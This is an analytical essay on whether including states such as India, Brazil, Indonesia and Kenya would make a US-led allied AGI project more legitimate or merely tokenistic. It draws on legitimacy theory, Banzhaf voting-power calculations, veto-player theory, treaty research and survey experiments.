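# Would including Global South states make an allied AGI project more legitimate?

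## What an allied AGI project is, and what legitimacy and tokenism mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that humans can do. An allied AGI project would build it under the sponsorship and oversight of the United States and a group of partner governments, instead of leaving the work to private companies or the United States alone. Nearly all the partners named in the main proposals are rich democracies, and neither of the two most detailed plans includes a Global South state as a founding member. The term "Global South" usually refers to the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania, which hold most of the world's population and often disagree with one another. Would admitting a few of them, such as India, Brazil, Indonesia or Kenya, make the project more acceptable to the world, or would it be tokenism,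 meaning that they were included only for show?

No allied AGI project exists, so no government has had to decide whether to join one and no public has lived under its decisions. The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from theories of what gives an international body the right to make rules, experiments in which people judge hypothetical institutions, the history of organisations such as the International Monetary Fund and the physics laboratory CERN, and what governments have asked for and signed up to on AI. All of it deserves somewhat less weight than direct evidence would. CERN never threatened to disrupt any country's economy, and people who rate a hypothetical treaty in a survey aren't affected by their answers.

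### A plan with nine founders

The most concrete proposal comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. Its *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) contains a plain-English draft treaty for an "Intelsat for AGI". Intelsat set up the first global communications satellite network, and Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues for using it as a model. The proposal defines AGI more strictly than the definition above, since the system must also do the tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise.

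Nine states would found the organisation. Five are the members of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. The other four are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, whose importance to the supply chain for advanced chips gives them bargaining power. Taiwan is at least as important to that supply chain, but the proposal leaves it out of the founding group to improve the odds that China will join later. China is not a founder either, on the presumption that the United States would refuse. The nine states have roughly 760 million inhabitants, about 9 per cent of humanity.

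Other governments and very large companies may join later as non-founding members by buying equity and accepting the rules, though companies get no vote. The main rule bans training any AI model with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. Members receive a share of profits proportional to their investment, some influence over decisions, and the right to buy frontier chips. Countries that supply more than 1 per cent of the investment each get a seat on the board of governors. The author expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If the project raised that much, a seat would cost more than $10 billion, which India could afford but Kenya almost certainly could not.

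States that stay outside the project are "in good standing" if they have verifiably kept below the training limit and have not attacked members, by cyber means or otherwise. They get a share of the equity and profits, paid access to some of the models, trade in AI products, a commitment that the project will not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and a fair share of any resources that AGI makes newly valuable. Other outside states lose all AI-related trade.

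Most of the Global South would qualify for good standing without changing anything, since few of its governments or companies could afford a training run of that size. So a country like Indonesia would already have a profit share and a promise of non-interference without joining. Membership would add chips, a return on whatever it invested, and a say in decisions. That say matters because the members would also decide who is in good standing and which applicants to turn away, and the United States would hold just over half the votes.

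The author calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population" but defends it as feasible, arguing that a small group agrees faster, that the United States has to see the deal as in its interest, and that the realistic alternative may be one country making all the decisions. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which introduces the plan and its companion notes, describes the core idea as giving non-US countries real influence over only a small number of decisions. Forethought presents all this as work in progress, and the author expects many of the specifics to be wrong. The reasons given count against waiting for the whole world to join, but they do not show that adding a tenth founder, such as India, would prevent a deal.

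The other detailed plan, Belfield's older *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), describes a US-led public-private partnership with liberal democracies in Europe and East Asia (including Taiwan), plus Canada and Australia. Belfield thinks members are unlikely to vote. Washington would make the decisions and would notify and consult allies, who could complain or leave. In a footnote on benefit-sharing, Belfield says the Global South's bargaining power needs further research. An earlier paper, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), proposed a single multinational facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI.

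The allied project has five main competitors:

- A US-only government project would be simpler to run and probably easier to secure, but would concentrate power in one state.
- Regulated private firms would carry on roughly as now, with more innovation and less central control.
- A UN-led project would be the most inclusive, and Forethought concedes that it would be more legitimate than the allied version, though much less feasible.
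- A project of middle powers would pool the computing capacity, talent and data of states other than the United States and China, which Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, see as the only escape from a choice between dependence on foreign AI and weakness without it.
- Wide international shareholding would let people, funds and governments anywhere buy into AGI companies, as Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes.

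Bostrom notes that a nationalised American project would exclude 95.8 per cent of the world's population from ownership and influence. Open shareholding is formally more inclusive, but Bostrom grants that people in poorer countries would each have very little influence, since influence would depend on wealth.

### Two senses of legitimacy, and two sources

People often mean different things by "legitimate." Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish a normative sense from a sociological one. An institution is normatively legitimate if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations, and sociologically legitimate if people widely believe it has that right. A project can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. It might meet every reasonable moral standard and still be hated in Jakarta, or become popular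 by offering free AI tutoring while giving nobody outside the founding group a say.

The question of a right to rule applies to Forethought's version of an AGI project, even though such a project might look like a research programme. It would forbid training runs in other countries, including non-members, and cut offenders out of trade. Buchanan and Keohane's definition counts this as ruling. According to a companion note in the Forethought series, the first project to reach AGI could become a de facto world government if AI progress accelerates sharply enough.

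Buchanan and Keohane argue that legitimacy should require less than justice, because people disagree too much about justice to use it as a shared test and because progress towards justice needs working institutions in the meantime. On their account, a legitimate institution must not persist in violating basic human rights. It should deliver benefits that no feasible alternative would deliver significantly better, roughly live up to its own stated goals and procedures, and give outsiders the information they need to challenge those goals. They also presume an institution illegitimate unless it has the continuing consent of democratic states that respect rights.

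Forethought's author admits that the founding group is unjust, but that does not by itself concede that the project would be illegitimate. Feasibility is a proper defence under the comparative standard, though it fails if a broader membership turns out to be available with tolerable drawbacks. But under the presumption about democratic consent, a project that describes itself as a coalition of democracies cannot treat the agreement of India, Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya as optional, because they all elect their governments. Belfield expects an allied project to raise fewer legitimacy concerns if several democratically accountable governments form it. Buchanan and Keohane give a reason to doubt how much that helps. Democratic governments answer to their own voters, and democracies tend to be richer, so their consent may secure a kind of accountability that harms the world's worst-off.

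The second pair of terms, input and output legitimacy, describes two reasons people accept decisions. *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation* (Scharpf, 1998) starts from Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Decisions have input legitimacy when they bind people because they express those people's own preferences (government by the people). They have output legitimacy when they deserve obedience because they solve problems that people could not solve alone, without oppressing minorities (government for the people). Scharpf was worried about economic interdependence in Europe, where the German central bank could set interest rates that raised unemployment in France, though no French voter had authorised the choice. An AGI project would extend the same gap between those who decide and those who live with the decision across most of the planet.

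Scharpf's account also suggests that giving states seats is not enough to solve the problem. Consensus has the strongest input legitimacy but may block any effective action. Majority rule allows faster action, but it gives the losers a reason to comply only if they share some common identity with the winners and can trust them to weigh the losers' welfare. Voters in Nairobi and Ohio have no such shared identity or trust. A state that joins and then loses every vote has formally taken part, but it may have no more reason to accept the outcome than if it had stayed out.

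### Whose acceptance

At least four audiences are involved, and they can want different things.

Excluded governments are the obvious audience. Their cooperation matters in practice because they can refuse to enforce limits on training, and they can host a competitor's data centres or give it diplomatic support. Their publics are a separate audience. A president may sign to get chips while voters see the deal as a surrender to Washington. Buchanan and Keohane cite the protests against the World Trade Organization, in which mobilised citizens disrupted meetings and made it politically harder for governments to support the WTO.

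Citizens of the founding states would pay for the project and have to live with it. Belfield expects extensive public debate in several countries over such a large and expensive programme. Whether voters would care about including Brazil or Kenya is an empirical question, and some might object to it as a loss of control or a security risk.

Rivals, above all China, are the hardest to win over. Belfield argues that a state that cannot outrun a US-only project must accept American dominance, negotiate, or threaten escalating coercion. Including allies should make such a state less afraid, because it is hard to secretly persuade several governments and companies to join a surprise attack. The argument seems to extend to India or Brazil, perhaps with more force, because neither depends on Washington for its defence as Japan does. But including either would reassure rivals only if the new member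 would hear of such a plan and be free to object. Belfield also expects adversaries to criticise the project whatever its membership, as they already criticise export controls on chips.

### How membership could raise acceptance

The simplest route to legitimacy is consent. A government that signs a treaty has agreed to its terms, and its citizens and neighbours may take that as a sign that the terms are tolerable. Buchanan and Keohane are sceptical of this where weak states are concerned. For such a state, joining the World Trade Organization is "hardly voluntary", because staying out costs so much. Forethought's plan reduces that pressure by offering benefits to outsiders in good standing, but adds some back by threatening exclusion from AI trade. Kenya's signature on those terms would be evidence, though weak, that Kenyans thought the project had a right to rule. But Buchanan and Keohane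 also observe that weak states usually have less to fear from powerful states inside an institution than outside one. A government that disliked the terms might therefore still reasonably sign.

Input legitimacy requires influence, which depends on whom the institution answers to. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of the World Bank, which has traditionally been highly accountable, but only to its biggest donors. The board of an AGI project with weighted votes could likewise scrutinise everything on behalf of the people who need protection least.

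Access to information gets less attention than votes but may matter more. Insiders know things about an institution that outsiders cannot check, and outsiders tend to assume the worst about what they cannot check. In ordinary international bodies, campaign groups and journalists close part of this gap. A project that guards its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI, which anyone can run once they have copied them) would shut most of those people out. A member government that could see safety tests and deployment plans might then check the project on behalf of the countries outside it. But giving a government this access also gives it to that government's spies and careless officials.

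Sharing benefits adds to a project's output legitimacy, and countries don't need to be members to receive them. Belfield's footnote gives two justifications for sharing. The moral one is that everyone bears some of the risk from AI, so everyone should share the gains. The other treats benefit-sharing as a deal, as in the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries that supply genetic resources receive part of what others earn from them. Belfield suggests that training data might play a similar role, and that the prospect of AI misuse in poorer countries gives rich ones a reason to pay. If money and access alone would win over most of the Global South, the case for making those countries members is much weaker.

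The last route concerns rival projects. Bostrom values open shareholding partly because it lets competitors buy into a project instead of resenting it. Membership could offer a similar alternative to states tempted to back a competing project, and those states now have another organisation they could join. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) contrasts clubs of like-minded states with bodies open to all, and classes the Shanghai-based organisation that governments founded by treaty in July 2026 as open. The value of this route depends on whether joining one side keeps a state out of the other. It may not do so for non-aligned governments, which deal with every great power and bind themselves to none.

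### The argument over early inclusion

The fullest case for bringing in Global South states early is Adan's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, a post written for the research organisation GovAI before the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. It is about talks on AI rules rather than a project to build AGI, so its arguments have to be checked before they are applied to such a project. Adan was responding to the habit of holding early discussions in the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI. The last two had a few members from the Global South, including Mexico, Colombia, India, Brazil and Senegal, but developed countries dominated both. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attributes this pattern to governments discussing AI in existing organisations, which admit states by economic rank or region.

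Adan acknowledges three reasons to prefer small forums. Small groups of similar countries reach agreement sooner. Most of the danger comes from the few countries that host leading developers, so coordination among them may remove most of it. Rules that begin in a small group can also spread, as the EU's data protection law did. All three reasons apply to an AGI project, and the second is even stronger there because very few states have the resources to build AGI.

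Against them Adan sets five arguments for inclusion, and these transfer less evenly:

- *Future participation.* AI capabilities spread as costs fall, and one country that lets a dangerous biological design tool be published can undo everyone else's caution. An AGI project with a training ban would need wide compliance for the same reason. But compliance is what Forethought's good-standing benefits are meant to buy, and Adan's argument does not show that seats would buy more of it.
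- *Buy-in.* Countries that take part early stay committed, and early agreements can lock in terms that latecomers resent. This applies squarely to a plan in which nine states write the treaty and the others accept it. Forethought's reply would be that the arrangements are interim, with definitive ones due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. Five years after AGI may be rather late to start bargaining.
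- *Competing coalitions.* Exclusion leaves room for others, and Adan pointed to China's Belt and Road programme and to an AI study group within BRICS, the grouping named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. WAICO has since made this argument look better.
- *Expertise.* Global South countries know about data labelling, policy and harms that rich countries seldom meet. For a project that hires companies to do the development this is a weak reason for membership, because it can recruit the people without admitting their governments. It is stronger for decisions about deployment.
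- *Ethics.* Those whom a decision deeply affects should have some say in it. This is Scharpf's gap between deciders and affected, and it gets wider as the technology gets more powerful.

Adan supports the point about buy-in with two failed treaties that rich countries negotiated largely among themselves, the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement. Those excluded did mistrust both treaties, but opposition from within the negotiating parties was decisive. France pulled out of the investment talks in 1998, and the European Parliament rejected the counterfeiting agreement in 2012 after protests across Europe. The two cases are therefore evidence about legitimacy among the members' own publics at least as much as among developing countries.

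### A test for tokenism

Tokenism here means giving a state visible membership without influence over decisions or a material share of the benefits. Motives are hard to prove and governments rarely admit to them, so it is better to look at what the new member can do. Four questions cover most of it:

1. Can it change a decision? A vote counts if there is some plausible split in which it tips the result. Consultation counts if the deciders have to respond and sometimes change course.
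2. Can it see what insiders see? Test results, training schedules and incident reports count. Communiqués do not.
3. Does it receive a material benefit, in money, computing capacity or access, beyond what it would have got by staying out?
4. Can it leave, or object in public, at a cost it can bear?

A state is a token member if the answer to all four questions is no. Other combinations need other names. A state with a yes only on the third question, for example, is a customer, which may suit it perfectly well. Graded membership is not tokenism by definition, but it can become tokenism. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), whose co-authors include Adan and Belfield, recommended two tracks for the AI summits. A core group of leading AI states would govern advanced AI, choose the hosts and steer the series, while a broader set of invited countries would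 discuss AI in the public interest. The invited countries would attend and speak, but they would score close to zero on the first question.

If Belfield is right that allies would only be consulted, a state like Kenya should be compared with weaker founders such as Canada, not with the United States. With the same right to be consulted, Kenya would be no more of a token than Canada. The fourth question is likely to be the hardest for any member to pass, because as the project's AI becomes more useful, a member's hospitals, ministries and firms come to depend on it more, which weakens any threat to leave.

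## What a vote would be worth, and whether more members make slowing down harder

Under Forethought's plan, equity determines voting power. The United States holds 52 per cent and the eight other founders together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent goes to countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent is for sale in stages to countries, companies and individuals outside the founding group.

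Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. Forethought intends this, to speed up decisions and make the US more likely to sign. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). These decisions include which company builds the AI, what constraints to put on its values, when to deploy a model and whether to reject an applicant.

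### Votes and voting power

A share of the votes is a poor guide to influence. Suppose three shareholders hold 49, 49 and 2 per cent of a company and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can win, so the smallest has as much influence as the others. If the shares are 52, 46 and 2, the largest shareholder decides everything and the other two have no influence.

The Banzhaf index measures this difference by counting, across every possible combination of yes and no votes, the cases in which a member's yes is decisive, meaning that the motion passes with it and would fail without it. A member's index is its share of all the decisive votes. In the first company each shareholder scores a third, and in the second one shareholder scores 100 per cent and the other two score zero. A member's index can move in the opposite direction from its voting weight. *Optimising the decision threshold in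 a weighted voting system* (2025) describes a change to the rules of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) that cut the voting weight of 38 countries but raised their voting power.

For ordinary decisions, the AGI project resembles the second company. The United States has all the voting power, so Japan and Germany have none, and Kenya would have none either.

### What four countries would hold

Forethought gives a rule for the reserved shares but doesn't calculate each country's share. The table applies the rule, assuming that all 184 UN members outside the founding group are in good standing and that the founders take nothing from the reserve. The populations come from Worldometer's *most populous countries* and, for Kenya, from Trading Economics.

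| Country | Population (millions) | Share of world population | Reserved equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 | 17.8% | 1.01% |
| Indonesia | 288 | 3.5% | 0.22% |
| Brazil | 214 | 2.6% | 0.17% |
| Kenya | 53 | 0.6% | 0.06% |

The four countries have about a quarter of the world's people and would receive about 1.5 per cent of the equity. If the other founders split their 15 per cent equally, New Zealand alone would have more than all four combined. India's share would rise to about 1.2 per cent if China were not in good standing, and fall to about 0.9 per cent if the founders also drew on the reserve.

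India's reserved share is almost exactly the 1 per cent needed for a seat on the board of governors, but eligibility probably depends on money paid in, and the reserved equity is free. If so, India would have to pay for a seat like anyone else. Indonesia, Brazil and Kenya would fall far short whether or not free equity counts.

Global South states would have more influence if they pooled their shares. The draft treaty is open to "economic areas" as well as countries, and gives the EU as an example. Africa's 54 UN members, with roughly 1.5 billion people, would together have about 2.5 per cent of the equity. That is more than twice India's share for a similar population, because half of the reserve is allocated without regard to population.

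It is also unclear whether reserved equity carries votes. Only members get a say in decisions, so a country presumably has to join before it can vote its shares.

### When a newcomer's vote would count

The nine founders together hold 67 per cent of the equity, just over the two-thirds needed for a major decision, so when they agree they need no other member's support. New members' votes can affect major decisions only when the founders disagree.

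Even then, reserved shares alone would not be enough. Suppose every country in good standing joined and voted its reserved shares, but none had yet bought any of the 23 per cent for sale. Only 77 points of equity would carry votes, and the American 52 would be 67.5 per cent of them. The United States would pass the two-thirds test without any ally. The only remaining check would be the separate count of founders, in which newcomers have no part, so every newcomer's voting power would be zero.

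The same thing happens if companies buy the shares, since companies get no vote. If they bought all 23 points, the United States would again have 67.5 per cent of the votes. The draft treaty requires two-thirds of the votes for major decisions but omits the main proposal's requirement that two-thirds of the founders also agree. Read literally, it would let the United States make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight.

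Newcomers do best if countries buy everything that is for sale. Suppose that eleven of them end up with 3 per cent each, using up all the equity outside the founding group, and that the eight smaller founders have equal shares. This is generous, since most of the reserve would in fact be scattered across the world, and a 3 per cent stake in a trillion-dollar project costs up to $30 billion. The Banzhaf index then gives these results:

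| Type of decision | United States | Each other founder | Newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Major, two-thirds of votes only | 66% | 1.3% | 2.1% each |
| Major, two-thirds of votes and of founders | 25% | 9.3% | 0.1% each |
| The same, with newcomers voting as a bloc | 20% | 7.6% | 19% for the bloc |

Under the full rule, a newcomer with 3 per cent of the equity has about one-eightieth of the power of a founder with less than 2 per cent. Any motion backed by six founders, including the United States, already has at least 61 per cent of the votes and needs support from at most two of the eleven newcomers, which it can nearly always get. So the clause that protects the smaller founders from the United States also removes most of the voting power the newcomers paid for.

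If the eleven voted as a bloc, they could stop any major decision on which the founders were not unanimous, which would make them almost as powerful as the United States. But the states able to spend $30 billion would mostly be rich ones such as France or Saudi Arabia, so this wouldn't be a Global South bloc, and India and Brazil might not want to vote with it.

A founder would have far more influence than a newcomer. If India signed as a tenth founder and took an equal part of the 15 per cent, seven of the ten founders would have to agree to a major decision, and India's voting power would be nearly 9 per cent. India would have about eighty times the influence of the newcomer in the example and would pay less.

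A well-known weakness of the index is that it treats every vote as an independent coin toss, whereas real governments have allies and habits. It also leaves out persuasion. Canada or India might persuade the United States in private without ever casting a decisive vote. The zeros are more reliable than the other figures, because a member with an index of zero can never cast a decisive vote, however the others vote.

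### Veto players and the default

A vote with real influence can also obstruct decisions. A common worry is that a large project could not stop quickly when a test produced an alarming result.

In the standard theory, developed by the political scientist George Tsebelis (1995), a veto player is a person or body whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. Change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their views move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally. A new veto player whose views fall between those of the existing ones makes little difference, since any change that satisfies the others will usually satisfy it too. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs* describes the usual conclusion that systems with many veto players keep their commitments better but adapt more slowly.

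In Forethought's plan, only the United States can block a major decision alone, though any four of the other founders can block one together. A state that buys in later has no veto of its own, so admitting Indonesia as a non-founding member would hardly slow the project down. The worry about adding members applies to new founders, because each decision would then depend on more governments.

Veto players protect the status quo, though, so their effect on a pause depends on whether training continues or stops by default. *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund* separates a member's power to prevent action from its power to initiate it. If training continues until members vote to stop it, a pause requires the power to initiate, which is hard to gather. If training instead stops at a checkpoint until members vote to resume it, members can keep it paused using only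 their power to prevent action.

As a rough estimate, if the United States votes yes on a motion, each other founder votes by coin toss, and only the count of founders matters, the motion passes 36 per cent of the time with nine founders and 27 per cent with twelve. The three extra founders reduce the chance of passing by the same amount whether the motion is to pause or to continue.

Real new members would not vote at random, and under a two-thirds rule their opinions matter as well as their number. If four of nine founders want to stop, they can block a motion to continue. But if three new founders join and all want to continue, the motion passes with eight votes out of twelve. So requiring consent to continue does not guarantee that a wider group will be more cautious. It would do so only if every founder had a veto, because then a new member could add an objection but could never outvote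 one.

A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, comes close to that. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the treaty, which is meant to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. Training runs large enough to be monitored would need the approval of both American and Chinese inspectors on site, and the treaty's monitoring body could pause a run that it found alarming. Adding an Indian inspector with the same right of refusal could only make a dangerous run harder to continue, but that inspector could also hold up a harmless run for reasons unrelated to safety.

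### How Forethought's project would stop

Forethought says that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. Yet the draft treaty has no procedure for voting to pause, and its list of major decisions does not include stopping a training run. The closest provision is a "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules that tie further development to safety tests and safeguards. Members must adopt this policy by two-thirds of the votes.

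The consequences depend on what that policy requires. If training must stop whenever a model passes some danger threshold, the pause is automatic and the number of members hardly matters. If the policy doesn't address this, pausing is presumably an ordinary decision, and the United States can stop or continue as it likes. The draft also doesn't specify whether training may begin before members have agreed on a policy. If training can begin first, every additional government with real voting power makes it harder to agree on any restraint.

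Releasing a model, by contrast, is a major decision, so it stays unreleased until a supermajority approves. The plan therefore requires broad consent to put an AI into use but leaves the pace of training largely to Washington. This is odd if the main danger comes from building the system. Regular votes on whether to continue training would fix this. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a risk monitoring team, separate from the people who manage the risks, estimate the probability of catastrophe at each development checkpoint. Members could vote after seeing each estimate.

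The founders would also have physical means of stopping the project. Half of its computing capacity would be in the United States and half in other founding states, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought proposes this to guard against American defection, such as Washington seizing full control after the project had created AGI. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a footnoted version of the same note, concedes that the United States could plausibly refuse. It offers a milder variant in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy its own if it thinks others are breaking the agreement. If the eight allies shared their half equally, each could remove about a sixteenth of the project's computing capacity.

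The milder variant would be a poor way to pause the project, because destroying chips is irreversible and the other fifteen-sixteenths would keep running. It would work better as a protest, though an expensive one. The stronger variant gives each founder a complete veto on continuing, so adding a tenth founder would make stopping easier. But that founder would also be one more government that might stop the project by mistake or threaten to stop it to extract money.

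The other safeguard is to encrypt the model weights, if technically feasible, and give each founder a part, so that two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before the weights could be read. Forethought mentions Shamir's secret sharing, a method for dividing a secret such as an encryption key. With nine founders and a threshold of six, the key is hidden in a random curve (a polynomial of degree five), and each founder receives one point on it. Any six points determine the curve and reveal the key, but five reveal nothing. Four founders could therefore keep a model locked by withholding their points. Six could unlock it without the United States, which may be another reason for Washington to object. Withholding points has no effect once a model is unlocked and running, so the safeguard mainly lets founders block the next use of the weights.

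Non-founding members have none of these powers. India could buy a larger stake than New Zealand and still have no data centre, no kill switch and no part of the key. Extending these powers to more states would weaken security, because each new site and keyholder is another target for theft.

Under a separate Forethought proposal that addresses pausing more directly, the United States would commit in advance to stop frontier development for one month once a panel of experts decided that AI progress had reached a set threshold. Delegates would spend that month at a convention drafting treaties on the most urgent problems, and they could extend it if they needed longer. Any country could send delegates if it verifiably paused too and did not steal model weights or behave aggressively in other ways. Most developing countries would qualify easily because they would have no frontier development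 to pause. But Forethought expects that the United States would probably still make the final decisions, and considers giving others more power much less feasible. Kenya could take part in the negotiations but would have no vote.

### Breadth and depth

Many scholars of international relations also think that a treaty can seldom be both broad, with many members, and deep, with strong commitments. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom gave the best-known version of this argument. Suppose eleven states, ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution, choose one pollution level for everybody by majority vote. The sixth state's preference wins. If only the five most willing states join, the third state's preference wins, and the agreement is much stricter. On this view, it is better to start small and admit others as they become more willing.

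Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, replied that the result depends on requiring every state to adopt the same policy, which most treaties do not do. The Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, let American and Japanese emissions differ. When states can accept different levels of commitment, Gilligan's model has no trade-off, and leaving out a reluctant state only loses what it would have contributed. Gilligan gives the example of the GATT, the postwar trade agreement, whose founders invited states widely and admitted India despite its protectionism.

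Both arguments apply to an AGI project, but to different parts of it. Members could easily have different obligations on money, chip exports or inspections, so there Gilligan is right, and Kenya's modest contribution need not reduce Japan's. But the central project trains its AI at one speed, so a pause is a single policy for everyone, like the single European currency that Gilligan gives as an exception. Adding members could therefore weaken restraint on the most important decision if the newcomers cared less about restraint than the founders. If they cared more, the same model predicts a stricter outcome. For ordinary decisions under Forethought's voting weights, new members make no difference either way, because the United States outvotes everyone else combined.

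The evidence from real treaties is mixed. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* finds that the GATT and its successor, the World Trade Organization, increased their members' trade most when they had the fewest members, and that the effect became statistically insignificant as more joined. That fits the pessimistic view, although the early members were unusual in other ways.

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined 211 global environmental treaties for features associated with more ratifications. Treaties with specific targets had 30 per cent fewer. Monitoring and enforcement provisions made no significant difference, though this may be because most of them were weak. Dispute settlement procedures were associated with 29 per cent more ratifications, and assistance for developing countries with 648 per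 cent more, or about seven and a half times as many. Assistance alone surely doesn't explain so large a difference, because negotiators tend to include aid in treaties they already want the whole world to join.

The same study also found that requiring unanimity, which gives every member a veto, did not significantly increase ratification. If an AGI project were like the treaties on ozone or desertification, developing countries would join for the assistance and care less about the voting rules. But an environmental treaty doesn't give anyone control over a technology that could upend the world economy, and governments might examine the voting rules much more closely in an agreement that did.

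More members can also dilute a project by widening its agenda. Velasco and colleagues note that the French AI summit broadened participation by adding topics such as the future of work, and warn that covering so many topics could entangle talks about advanced AI in wider social and regulatory disputes. A safety vote could stall in the same way if members used it to reopen the argument about chips or profits.

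### Would developing states vote to slow down?

There is a good case that Global South members would not vote to slow development. A country with few doctors and teachers has much to gain from cheap AI that can do some of their work, so it loses more from each month of delay than Switzerland does. Slower development would also delay the benefits that Forethought's plan offers to countries in good standing. Global South governments may also suspect that a pause would preserve the lead of whoever already has the best systems. A state that depends on the United States for chips might simply vote as the US government wished.

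The opposite case starts from who bears the risk. If a misaligned AI caused a global catastrophe, India would suffer about 18 per cent of the harm, going by population, but would own only about 1 per cent of the equity. The United States would suffer about 4 per cent of the harm and own 52 per cent of the equity. On those figures alone, India should be much more cautious than the United States. The figures leave out India's gains from using AI, which could easily be worth more than a share of the profits. But those gains depend on what others choose to sell and at what price, while India would bear the risk whatever they chose. India and Kenya also have many workers in outsourced office jobs, which are among the easiest for AI to replace, so their governments might want time to adjust.

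These arguments conflict less than they seem to, because a government could want today's AI in every clinic by next year and still want the training of more powerful models to wait. The founders could offer such a government generous access now in exchange for its support for a pause later. This bargain would be most useful with a state whose vote could affect the outcome. India would have nearly 9 per cent of the voting power to bargain with as a founder, but almost nothing as an ordinary buyer of equity.

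## What surveys and experiments say about seats versus benefits

A state that joined Forethought's project after the founding would have almost no voting power. Its membership might still make the project more acceptable, because few citizens would calculate a Banzhaf index and many might like having their country included. Researchers can test this kind of reaction by describing an institution to several thousand people, varying the description at random, and comparing how much confidence each group expresses. They have mostly done this for the UN, the IMF and climate talks, so the results are only a rough guide to an AGI project.

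### Equal say and equal benefits

*Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations* (Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg, 2019) makes the most direct comparison of representation and benefits. It reports a late 2016 online survey of about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States. Most respondents read a short statement crediting an international body with one good quality, for example that the UN holds its meetings about military conflicts in public. A control group read no statement. Everyone then rated their confidence in the body from 0 to 10. They did this once each for the UN's work on security, the UN's work on climate change, and the IMF.

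Three of the six qualities concern how a body makes decisions and three concern its results:

| Quality in the statement | Type | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good effects on democracy within countries | Results | 0.53 |
| Efficient decision-making | Procedure | 0.46 |
| Open decision-making | Procedure | 0.43 |
| Equal distribution of benefits | Results | 0.38 |
| Effective problem-solving | Results | 0.37 |
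| Equal say in decisions | Procedure | 0.26 |

All six effects are statistically significant. The largest is about the size of the control group's gap in confidence between the UN Security Council and the IMF, though all six look small on an eleven-point scale. On average, results raised confidence by 0.43 points and procedure raised it by 0.38, so results did not clearly matter more.

Equal say, the quality closest to having a seat, raised confidence least. Equal benefits raised it one and a half times as much, though this difference may be chance. The researchers compared each group only with the control group, and about 820 people read each statement about each body, which is too few to measure a gap of 0.13 precisely. The two procedural qualities that did better are awkward for an AGI project. Openness is hard for an organisation that has to guard its model weights, and decisions would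 probably take longer with more founders.

The effects also varied by institution. For the IMF, every quality except equal say significantly raised confidence. For the UN's security work, only openness and the effects on democracy did, and for climate, none did. Equal say was significant only when the researchers pooled all three bodies, partly because the pooled sample was larger. Dellmuth and colleagues suggest that people may demand more of institutions with more authority, and the IMF has the most of the three. If so, people would care a good deal about the design of a project that could ban training runs in other countries. But the researchers offer four other explanations, including that people know less about the IMF and so react more strongly to what they learn about it.

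The experiment does not fully separate the effect of representation from the effect of results. A person who reads that a body gives everyone an equal say learns nothing about its results, and may assume they will be fairer too. The researchers also did not test qualities in combination, so they could not tell whether an equal say still adds legitimacy when a body already shares its benefits. My best reading is that representation has a small positive effect, some of which may come from the results people expect it to bring.

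### Would the founders' own citizens object?

Founding governments may worry that their voters would resent sharing control. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017), in *Towards a More Nuanced Understanding of How International Pooling of Authority May...*, tested a version of this worry on 1,600 Germans and 1,600 Americans. Respondents read about a "Global Climate Conference" at which 190 countries negotiate how far each must cut its emissions. The researchers varied whether the conference decided by consensus or by majority, and whether its decisions took effect automatically or needed national legislative approval. They asked respondents whether the conference served an important role in society and whether it should continue to make decisions.

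Neither change made a significant difference on average. Most respondents passed the comprehension checks and recognised that automatic implementation left their country with less control, so misunderstanding alone does not explain the result.

The estimates are imprecise, though. Reading the version with the least national control instead of the one with the most could have changed the share of Germans who fully agreed that the conference was important by anything from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 3. For Americans, the range was from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 13. These figures are consistent with a moderate backlash in Germany but not with a large one in the United States. Americans who believed that their country had no control saw the conference as less legitimate, whichever version they had read. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the US government could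 share some control more easily than it could appear to give it all up.

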